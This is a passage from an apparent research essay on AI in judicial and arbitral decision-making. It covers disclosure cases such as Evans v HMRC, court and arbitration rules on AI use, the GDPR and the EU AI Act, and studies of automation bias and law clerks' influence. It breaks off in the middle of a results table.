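The same order of events counted in the judge's favour in *Anderson*, but the evidence for it was weaker in Colombia. The Cartagena judgment set out its legal reasons before the chatbot's answers, but the judge may not have worked in that order. However, because he included the questions and answers in the judgment, the parties and the higher court could compare them with the rest of his reasoning, which was impossible in Chubut.

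### Judges who disclose what they used AI for

The British tax tribunal's decision in *Evans v HMRC* (2025) is an example of fuller disclosure of AI use. Judge Christopher McNall was deciding a procedural dispute between taxpayers and HMRC, the UK tax authority, over the disclosure of documents. He wrote that he had used AI to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He said he had not used it for legal research and had weighed the arguments entirely himself. He thought the case was suitable for AI use because he was deciding it on written submissions alone and did not have to judge whether anyone was telling the truth.

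McNall's account covers most of what a party would want to know, including the AI's task, how he checked its work and the limits on its use. But the account is his own, and the summaries he used could have left something out, like the briefings in the Australian cases. Still, the parties had written the submissions themselves, so they could look for any of their arguments that the decision had missed, and they knew from the disclosure where an omission might have come from.

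Judges who are open about using AI can also attract criticism. In February 2026, in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, the federal Fifth Circuit commented on an interview in which Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas judge, had described using AI in an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the court's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The court admitted that it did not know whether the interview concerned the case before it. The company JetStream replied on its blog that Rodriguez had already written his opinion when he ran the same evidence through AI to compare the results. On that account, he had used AI in the way that the Colombian court accepted. (Rodriguez also co-wrote the survey of federal judges.) If courts rebuke judges who describe such experiments, other judges may keep quiet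 about theirs.

In South Africa, Judge Opperman of the Johannesburg High Court agreed with the main ruling in *FJL v TGO* (2026) but wrote a separate judgment, partly about AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026), she argued that the judiciary should control how courts develop, buy and use AI systems, so that independent judicial reasoning stays central. This concern extends beyond the individual judge, because a ministry or company that chose the system used to summarise every case could influence many decisions without taking part in them.

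### What the outcomes turned on

| Case | Use of AI, alleged or admitted | How it ended | Did the court decide whether the judge or arbitrator had handed over the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CorMedix* (US, 2025) | Intern's research with ChatGPT | False content: judge withdrew the opinion and reached the same result again | No |
| *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, Judge Wingate's case (US, 2026) | Clerk's drafting with Perplexity | False content and errors of law: injunction vacated, new judge | No |
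| Chubut conviction (Argentina, 2025) | Judge's use of a chatbot on at least one section | Reasons that the appeal court could not trace to the judge: new trial | Partly; it could not tell how much he had handed over |
| T-323 (Colombia, 2024) | Judge's questions to ChatGPT | No violation of due process | Yes; he had decided for himself |
| *LaPaglia v. Valve* (US, 2025) | Alleged drafting and fact-finding by AI | No jurisdiction | No |
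| *Phillips v. Parlade* (US, 2026) | Alleged total reliance on AI | Judicial immunity | No; it did not matter for immunity |
| *Evans v HMRC* (UK, 2025) | Disclosed summaries | The judge described his use in the decision itself | Nobody had alleged it |

*FJL v TGO* is not in the table because Opperman's remarks were a separate comment on how courts should use AI. In the other cases, only the Colombian court clearly ruled on whether the judge had made the decision, and it found that the judge had. The Argentine court came close to ruling on this, but the defendant won because nobody could follow the judge's reasoning, which is easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot had convicted him.

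False content has been the easiest problem to prove because anyone can look up a case and find that it does not exist. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, contrasts these errors with omissions, such as a missed precedent or fact, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the work. Williams also reports that a New York court committee would let judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. None of the American cases in the table tested that distinction, since the fabrications were wrong whether the AI had only drafted or had also exercised judgment.

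The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often judges rely too heavily on AI. They came to light mostly through invented citations, out-of-place chatbot text or the judge's own disclosure. A judge who accepts the conclusion on the merits in a clean, accurate AI draft leaves no such trace. If the judge in Chubut had deleted one sentence before signing, the appeal court might have had no reason to ask who wrote the rest. Jaitley and colleagues point out that AI tools connected to legal databases can reduce the number of fake cases, but that it is harder to stop them misstating what a real case decided. As tools improve, losing parties will have fewer obvious errors to find, even if judges are leaving more of the decision to AI.

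## Where do current rules draw the line for AI?

A losing party that cannot find an error in a decision may still be able to show that the judge or arbitrator broke a rule about using AI. Courts, arbitral institutions and legislatures have written many such rules since 2024. Nearly all reserve the decision for a person, but they differ on which tasks leading up to it AI may do. Compliance also often depends on facts that only the decision-maker can know.

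### New York and Quebec

In October 2025, New York's state courts adopted an interim AI policy for all their judges and staff. The policy, which accompanies the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), allows them to use only AI tools on an approved list, and only after a training course. The court system can check both requirements from its own records. Users must also review a tool's output thoroughly. Judges must keep AI out of "the decision-making tasks a judge is ethically obligated to perform", though normally only the judge knows whether they have done so.

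The courts' advisory committee on AI addressed judicial opinions more specifically in an appendix to the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). Judges may use approved tools for "assistance with drafting or editing", but the help must not "obscure or usurp" the judge's authorship or legal analysis. This is slightly stricter than Williams's summary that judges may delegate drafting but not judgment, because a judge who signs a finished draft unchanged has arguably given up authorship. The appendix does not require judges to reach a conclusion before asking for a draft.

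It is also unclear which tool a New York judge could use. The policy warns that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal writing because it may invent citations and analysis. But none of the tools on the approved list of October 2025 was designed for legal drafting. The list consisted of general-purpose chatbots, including the free version of ChatGPT, and products for software developers and translators.

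The same appendix bars judges from using AI to investigate facts or add to the evidence. Anyone can check for this if an unfamiliar fact appears in an opinion. The appendix also cites an older ethics rule that requires a New York judge who consults a disinterested legal expert to tell the parties, give them a copy of any written advice and let them respond. Judges need not do this when they talk to their own law clerks. The appendix leaves open whether a model is more like the clerk or the expert. If it counted as an expert, the parties would see its advice in time to answer it, much as the 1938 *Morgan* ruling required for proposed findings.

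Quebec's courts allow much less use of AI. Their joint guidelines, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, date from 31 August 2026, some months after a newspaper found a ruling that cited non-existent cases. They advise judges not to use generative AI (systems that produce new text or other content) for legal reasoning, assessing evidence, deciding the outcome or drafting the analytical parts of a decision. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reported that judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but the official text excludes draft judgments from that permission, which leaves texts such as speeches.

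The guidelines allow chronologies of facts that the judge has already identified, and "strictly descriptive" summaries of testimony or documents. They distinguish descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said and in what order, from normative selection, which means choosing what is relevant, decisive or credible and is reserved for judges. The distinction helps identify prompts that ask for normative selection, such as "list the weaknesses in this witness's account". It fails when the summary has to be much shorter than the original, because any summariser must then leave things out, and doing that sensibly requires judging what matters.

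Confidentiality rules out most of the remaining uses. Under the guidelines, judges should not give an AI tool their draft judgments, notes on a pending case or legally protected information, and for now should not upload recordings of hearings. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material connected with deliberations falls outside these categories. The courts intend to revisit the guidelines if they get a secure system of their own. They did not wait for one because, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), several judges were already using AI tools personally by 2024, without institutional oversight.

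One item on the checklist is whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. That record would be good evidence that the analysis came first, which counted in the judge's favour in *Anderson* and in the Colombian ChatGPT case. But judges are free to ignore the checklist, and the courts' announcement, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines themselves as recommendations. The consequences can be more serious for arbitrators in the province. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that the Quebec Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because AI had helped to write the reasons.

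### England and Wales, and the US federal courts

The guidance for judges in England and Wales is more permissive about summaries but requires more reading. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, but adds that judges "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who read only an accurate briefing, as the Australian minister did in *McQueen*, would break this rule. Compliance would be easy to check against access records, but under the same guidance judges generally need not describe their research or preparatory work. The tax judge in *Evans v HMRC* volunteered such a description, but a judge who had read only the AI summaries could lawfully have said nothing.

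The English guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment dates from October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so a judge who finds a model's analysis convincing could conclude that the advice no longer applies. Quebec's limit does not depend on the quality of the tools, because its courts regard judging as exclusively human.

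In October 2026 the English judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI may "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI material. Judges may use only approved tools with web access switched off. Technicians can enforce this last requirement, which makes it harder for a tool to bring in facts from outside the record. The use of such facts was part of LaPaglia's complaint about his arbitrator.

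Some English judges already use AI to help anonymize finished judgments, according to a speech by Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge on AI, reported in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). The judge first writes the judgment in the normal way, and the tool then suggests edits. This carries little risk of giving up the decision, because the judge has already made and explained it. Quebec advises against giving draft judgments to a tool for confidentiality reasons, which would seem to rule out this use there for now.

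The US federal courts have only temporary guidance, which they distributed in July 2025, according to FedScoop. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described it to the Senate as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, but a losing party cannot enforce a caution. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for American judges published in a legal journal, warns that judges who get information or advice from AI may rely on material the parties had no chance to rebut. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) accepts AI for summarising briefs and drafting "routine administrative orders", which is narrower than what New York permits.

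Rules addressed to judges can miss the people who do the drafting. A clerk and an intern introduced the false material in the two federal orders that judges withdrew in July 2025. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* surveyed the country's courts, and only three said they had rules on how law clerks could use generative AI. The English guidance asks judges to discuss AI use with their staff, while New York's rules bind staff directly. Even an honest judge may give a wrong answer about AI use. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) observed that some judges may be using generative AI "without realizing it" because ordinary software now includes it.

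### A bill that punishes what anyone can check

In November 2026, New York state senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill to discipline judges whose orders contain "fabricated legal authority", meaning cases or statutes that do not exist. The state's judicial conduct commission would investigate the judge's culpability and whether the fabrication affected the outcome (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). Hinchey hopes to pass the bill in 2027.

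A fabricated citation is easy to prove, but it is poor evidence of whether the judge made the decision. Under the bill, a judge could face discipline for missing one fake citation after thinking hard about a case, but not for signing an accurate AI opinion unread. The bill also gives judges a reason to verify citations but no new reason to reconsider the conclusion. It may still help, because a judge who opens every cited case is more likely to notice one that supports the opposite conclusion.

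### What consent changes in arbitration

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, published a guideline on AI in 2025. Under the guideline, arbitrators should not give up their decision-making powers to AI, and should avoid giving it legal research, analysis of facts or law, or the application of law to facts if this could influence a decision. The Young ICCA Guide is less strict about human secretaries and allows them to research the law and draft parts of the award. The institute also encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using AI, and to refrain if the parties disagree. Although a party knows whether it was consulted, it cannot know whether an undisclosed tool influenced the result. The guideline is binding only if the parties or the tribunal adopt it.

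The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI. They also include a rule that is easier to test, which bars arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. If that rule had governed LaPaglia's case, he could have relied on the unfamiliar facts in the award. He would have needed to show that those facts came from AI, but not that a chatbot wrote the award. The American Arbitration Association's guidance, as Bloomberg Government describes it, goes further on openness by requiring arbitrators to disclose their use of AI tools, though enforcing that requirement depends on someone discovering undisclosed use.

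In the same association's AI Arbitrator, software drafts the award and a human then reviews it, which is the opposite of what the Chartered Institute recommends. The association expects this to cut the time for a small construction case from 60–75 days to 30–45. The lack of any ruling before the text arrived counted slightly against the judge in *Crinion* and *Cojocaru*, but it is not evidence either way in an AI Arbitrator case, because the parties agreed that the software would draft first.

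Consent can have this effect because an arbitrator's duty comes from the parties. An arbitrator who was appointed to hear a dispute and write an award, but instead signs a machine's recommendation, has not done the job the parties assigned. The parties can, however, appoint someone to review a machine's recommendation. Review is then the human's only substantive task, so a complaint that the human skipped it is simpler to state than P's or Russia's, though the evidence would still be in private hands.

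Much then depends on what the parties think "review" means. The association describes the human as checking the draft for accuracy, which an arbitrator could do by correcting every date and figure without asking whether the right side won. If the agreement requires no more than that, the parties have consented to let the machine decide the case and a human correct its errors. If they expect the arbitrator to reach an independent view of the merits, the agreement should say so, and should ideally give the arbitrator the full file and enough paid time to read it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that American courts might not enforce an award if no human signed off on it.

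Consent also has to be real. Two building firms that choose a quick, cheap procedure for a small claim know roughly what they are giving up. But the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where one side often writes the arbitration clause and the other accepts it with the rest of the contract.

Legislators may restrict what parties can agree to. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decision-making to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. David Horton, the law professor who commented on LaPaglia's case, thinks an outright state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, which prevents states from interfering with the basic features of arbitration.

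### When does a human's part count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

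Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations could try to avoid it by adding a person who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities rejected this workaround in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

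The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A person who had been turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that only lenders made decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the only company able to explain the score would not have counted as making a decision.

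The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. Such evidence seldom exists for tribunal secretaries and law clerks. Nobody can count how often a judge follows a clerk's advice, but a benefits agency that uses a model to recommend outcomes can count how often its officials depart from the recommendations. A very low rate would suggest that the officials draw strongly on the recommendations, but the rate would also be very low if they had checked each one and nearly all were right.

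The judgment concerned numerical scores that one company supplied to another, and the court did not set a percentage. It is uncertain whether a draft decision from an agency's own language model would count in the same way. There is a strong argument that it should, because a complete set of reasons for refusing a claim gives the official more guidance on what to do than a score does. But an official can check a draft's reasons against the file, whereas the lender could not see how SCHUFA had reached its score.

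The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make most decisions that significantly affect people this way, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the person affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful. It also lets the government specify by regulation what counts.

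The Information Commissioner's Office explained the idea in more detail in AI guidance it wrote under the earlier law. Reviewers should be actively involved, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the system's output. Organisations should record how often reviewers accept or reject that output. If reviewers routinely agree with it and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

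This reverses the burden of proof in most of the cases about secretaries and clerks, where it fell on the challenger. Russia had to prove that the *Yukos* arbitrators had not decided for themselves, and P had to overcome two arbitrators' denials. Under the British guidance, an organisation that can produce only its staff's assurances will struggle to show meaningful human involvement. The remedy is milder, however. A finding of no meaningful involvement usually leads to information and a fresh review by a human, but does not by itself overturn the decision.

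### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates the tool as well as its user. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, or for similar uses in arbitration and other dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that AI can support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The high-risk category excludes systems for purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, and generally excludes those that only improve work a human has already completed. This second exclusion is close to the help with language that Quebec allows.

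Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An inspector can test whether a court's software has an override, but finding one does not show that a judge ever considered using it.

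The Act's record-keeping rules may matter more for proof. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category. They cover systems *intended* for judicial work, so a judge who privately consults an ordinary chatbot may leave no such log. The Act also gives a losing party no general right to read the logs. The Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 states, has drafted guidelines for courts that would guarantee access to a human judge and prevent AI output from being binding.

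| Rule | Most that AI may do | What others can check | What rests on the decision-maker's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York courts | Help to draft opinions | Approved tool; completed training | Thorough review; own legal analysis |
| Quebec courts | Descriptive summaries and chronologies | Little, unless the judge kept a record of prior analysis | Nearly everything |
| England and Wales | Summaries and other support | Approved tool; web access off | Reading the documents; verifying output |
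| US federal interim guidance | No clear limit below deciding | Little | Keeping core functions |
| New York bill | No limit | Whether cited law exists | Whether the judge decided |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | Tasks that could not influence a decision | Whether the arbitrator consulted the parties | Whether AI had any influence |
| AI Arbitrator | Recommend and draft the award | The parties' agreement; that a human issued the award | How closely the human reviewed it |
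| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | Decide alone only under an exception | How often people follow the output | Why they followed it |
| UK 2025 Act | Decide alone in most cases, with safeguards | Reviewers' authority; rates of acceptance and rejection | Whether they weighed each case |
| EU AI Act | Assist with facts and law | Design, override and logs | Whether the judge considered overriding |

Williams criticises New York's rules for substituting procedure for evidence. Approving a tool certifies that it is technically safe, not that it suits a given task. The rules also require judges to review the tool's output without providing information on how often it fails or which failures reviewers tend to miss. The same criticism applies to most of the rules in the table. A judge can complete the training, use an approved tool and read the whole draft, and still accept a conclusion they would have rejected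 if they had started from the case file.

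## Do people who review a draft still judge for themselves?

Most rules on AI in judging, like the older rulings on secretaries and clerks, depend on a person being able to read someone else's draft and still reject it. In *P v Q*, Popplewell assumed that an experienced judge can do this. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on people who are not judges.

### Do law clerks change Supreme Court votes?

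William Rehnquist, a US Supreme Court clerk who later became Chief Justice, thought it unreasonable to suppose that an eminent judge would abandon his views because a "stripling clerk" told him to. But *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) includes a story about Richard Posner, who later, as a judge, insisted on writing his own opinions. While clerking for Justice William Brennan, Posner apparently misunderstood his instructions and drafted an opinion for the wrong side. Brennan and other justices found the draft convincing enough to change their votes.

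This kind of influence is hard to measure because a justice may have hired clerks who already agreed with him, as in the dispute over Blackmun. *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2006) used data on the party loyalties of 532 former clerks. Bonica and colleagues object that researchers using this approach can mistake a gradual change in a justice's own views for clerks' influence.

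Bonica and colleagues got around the problem by using the timing of clerk hiring. Justices chose their clerks about ten months before the clerks started, so the politics of this year's clerks should reflect what the justice thought last year or earlier. If a justice's votes shift when a more conservative group arrives, and the shift is not part of a longer trend, the clerks are a likely cause. The researchers estimated clerks' politics from their political donations, which they found for 72% of 1,599 clerks. They compared each justice's votes from one term to the next, using 66,209 votes cast between 1960 and 2009.

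When a justice's clerks were one standard deviation more conservative, the justice's share of conservative votes rose by about one percentage point. In the 2000s, when the Court decided an average of 92 cases a term, that was roughly one vote a year. Justices cast an average of about 4% more conservative votes with their most conservative group of clerks than with their most liberal one. The difference was 12% in closely divided cases, 17% in cases that reached the front page of the *New York Times* and 22% in cases that experts rated as legally major.

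Bonica and colleagues reasoned that if justices were leaving decisions to clerks, clerks would have the most influence in minor cases, where the justices cared least. They found almost no effect in those cases, so they concluded that clerks had persuaded the justices. Under the English test, a judge persuaded by a clerk has still made the decision. The Hague court's phrase in *Yukos*, "without influence from third parties", is harder to reconcile with these results. The results also cast doubt on the idea that close attention protects a judge from influence, since clerks had the most effect in the cases where the justices presumably paid the most attention.

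The causal claim depends on justices not choosing clerks to suit views they expect to hold later. Clerks' politics were linked to a justice's votes in the term they worked for that justice, but not in the two terms before or after, which supports this assumption. The measure of clerks' politics is based on donations and is rough, because few clerks donated before their clerkships and many never donated. The researchers' simulation suggests that, because of the missing data, the true effect could be twice as large as estimated.

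Bonica and colleagues inferred persuasion from the pattern of cases, since nobody observed the conversations. They also found no sign that long-serving justices were harder to influence. That does not support Popplewell's argument from experience, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

### Accepting a wrong answer

The clerk study cannot show whether the justices voted correctly, but in an experiment with AI, the researcher can know the right answer and control whether the AI gives it. Williams takes two measures from research on automation: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

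In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people to look for "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task while still reasoning about the whole. The distinction is close to the one between delegation and abdication.

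Each participant answered seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

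In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed about four in five of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

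The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

| Condition | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Did not follow it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 20.2% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 25.4% |
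| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 27.7% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect the choice of puzzles. People without AI got more than half of them wrong, so many participants would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better estimate of the harm, although it includes people who never opened the chat. Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, but people still followed most of them. Judges rarely get such feedback, because an appeal may take a year and many decisions are never appealed.

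At these rates, human review could be worse than no review. Suppose an assistant answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and reviewers consult it every time and behave as in the first experiment. They would reject about 10 of its 50 wrong answers but also about 69 of its right ones, leaving at most 891 correct answers instead of 950. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable assistant, but the example shows that human review does not always make decisions more accurate. A legal system that requires human review therefore needs another reason as well, such as the parties' choice of arbitrator or a judge's accountability.

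Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. Applying them to judges requires more caution, because the participants solved puzzles for little or no money, while a judge has professional training, more time and hears from two opposing parties. If a mistake in a draft harms one side, that side's submissions will often contain the correction, but this only helps if the judge reads them.

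### Do experience and forming a view first help?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) tested the effect of experience more directly. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that the researchers said an AI had suggested. They had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse than when it was right. Long experience might partly protect judges too, although radiologists learn from biopsies which of their earlier readings were wrong, and judges have no equivalent.

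*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists experiments in which judges and jurors were prone to anchoring, where an initial figure or suggestion pulls a person's own estimate towards it. This is a reason to form a view before opening a draft. But the review also lists experiments that found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A judge who forms a view first may then keep to it even when the draft is better.

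In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, and it did not noticeably slow them down.

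Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported a more encouraging result in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people changed the ingredients of a meal to make it healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people rely less on wrong suggestions than they did when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so busy judges might well skip such a step if it were optional.

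### Can writing with AI change the writer's mind?

If writing tests a judge's reasoning, as Richard Posner thought, an assistant that supplies the sentences could interfere with the test. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language model, set to favour one side, that suggested text as they typed. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their stated opinions had also moved towards it.

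The participants had little at stake and heard no opposing argument, so the experiment does not show that a judge would change a verdict in the same way. But it raises doubts about a judge's claim to have used AI only for the wording. If the suggestions also shifted the judge's opinion, the judge might sincerely report having agreed with the draft all along. The arbitrators' statements that satisfied the court in *P v Q* would not reveal this influence, even if they were honest.

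### When AI help improves review

Reviewers without AI also make mistakes, especially in a hurry. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 default judgments that the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted to companies collecting debts. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. The court should have refused 4% of them outright and reduced the sum in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before the court ruled. The court's lawyers had an average of about four minutes to check each case, and the files averaged 55 pages.

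The researchers built an AI assistant that checked each case against seven legal requirements and linked its recommendations to highlighted passages in the court papers. They tested it on 66 law students. Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. The gains were largest when finding the answer took a long search through the documents, where students with the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors.

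The highlighted passages may explain part of the success. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations, while checkable evidence made them less likely to. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students. Highlighting the important parts of legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. A draft judgment resembles an explanation more than a highlighted document, because its author wrote it to justify a result.

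The requirements in the Los Angeles cases also raised questions with fairly definite answers, such as whether the file contained a signed declaration. Researchers can mark a student wrong on that question, but they would find it much harder to write an answer key for whether a witness was lying.

### What happened when judges used AI on real cases?

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment on sitting judges, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

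Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly and the measured quality of the writing rose slightly. Judges used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and support drafting. The specific training led them to use it more to improve and summarise text, and less to produce whole documents.

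This is good evidence that AI can help overloaded courts without an obvious loss of quality, but much weaker evidence that the judges still decided the cases themselves. A judge could resolve more cases with AI drafts whether she checked every draft or signed them unread. Careless review would raise the appeal rate only if the drafts were often wrong and the losing parties noticed.

No experiment appears to have given judges correct and incorrect AI drafts in their own pending cases and counted the errors they caught. Such a study would be hard to justify, since someone might lose a case because of an error the researchers planted. Researchers could use closed cases instead. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a suitable design in education. They gave experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, told some that a person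 had scored it and others that AI had, and examined how the experts revised the score.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Williams calls visible mistakes, like the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, errors of commission. In a legal draft, these include misquoted documents and false accounts of what a court decided, and a reviewer can check each against its source. An error of omission leaves nothing in the draft to check, so Williams thinks only redoing the work will reveal it.

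He gives the example of a New York judge who saw AI-written filings that ignored binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division. He argues for his conclusion but did not test it in an experiment. It also depends on what the reviewer already knows, since a judge who has read both sides' submissions has done part of the work of checking the draft.

A checklist can turn some omissions into visible errors. The Los Angeles assistant checked every file for a signed declaration, so a missing one showed up as a failed requirement. This works when someone can list in advance what a file must contain. A standard checklist for visa cases could not have included the fact that the daughter needed a kidney from her father.

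### A consistent style of judging

Drafts can also lean in one direction without containing an obvious error. In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, a factor they considered legally irrelevant. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent little weight. Law students in a later study did the opposite.

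GPT-4o decided the case 100 times, and its decisions were much like the students'. When precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Posner and Saran then told it to reason like a legal realist, who gives weight to the moral and practical consequences of a ruling. Its reasons sounded more realist, but it still upheld the conviction every time. A judge who asks a model to take a different approach may therefore get the same result even if the reasons change.

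They also tested o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. All except GPT-4.1 produced decisions more like the students' than the judges'.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case, a car accident that left a passenger with $750,000 in damages for pain and similar harm. The question was which state's law should apply. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. In some versions, the case was heard in a Wyoming court, which had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it was heard in South Dakota, whose looser standard generally pointed to the law of the state where both people had lived. An earlier study had given the same case to 61 federal judges.

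| Decision-maker | Chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
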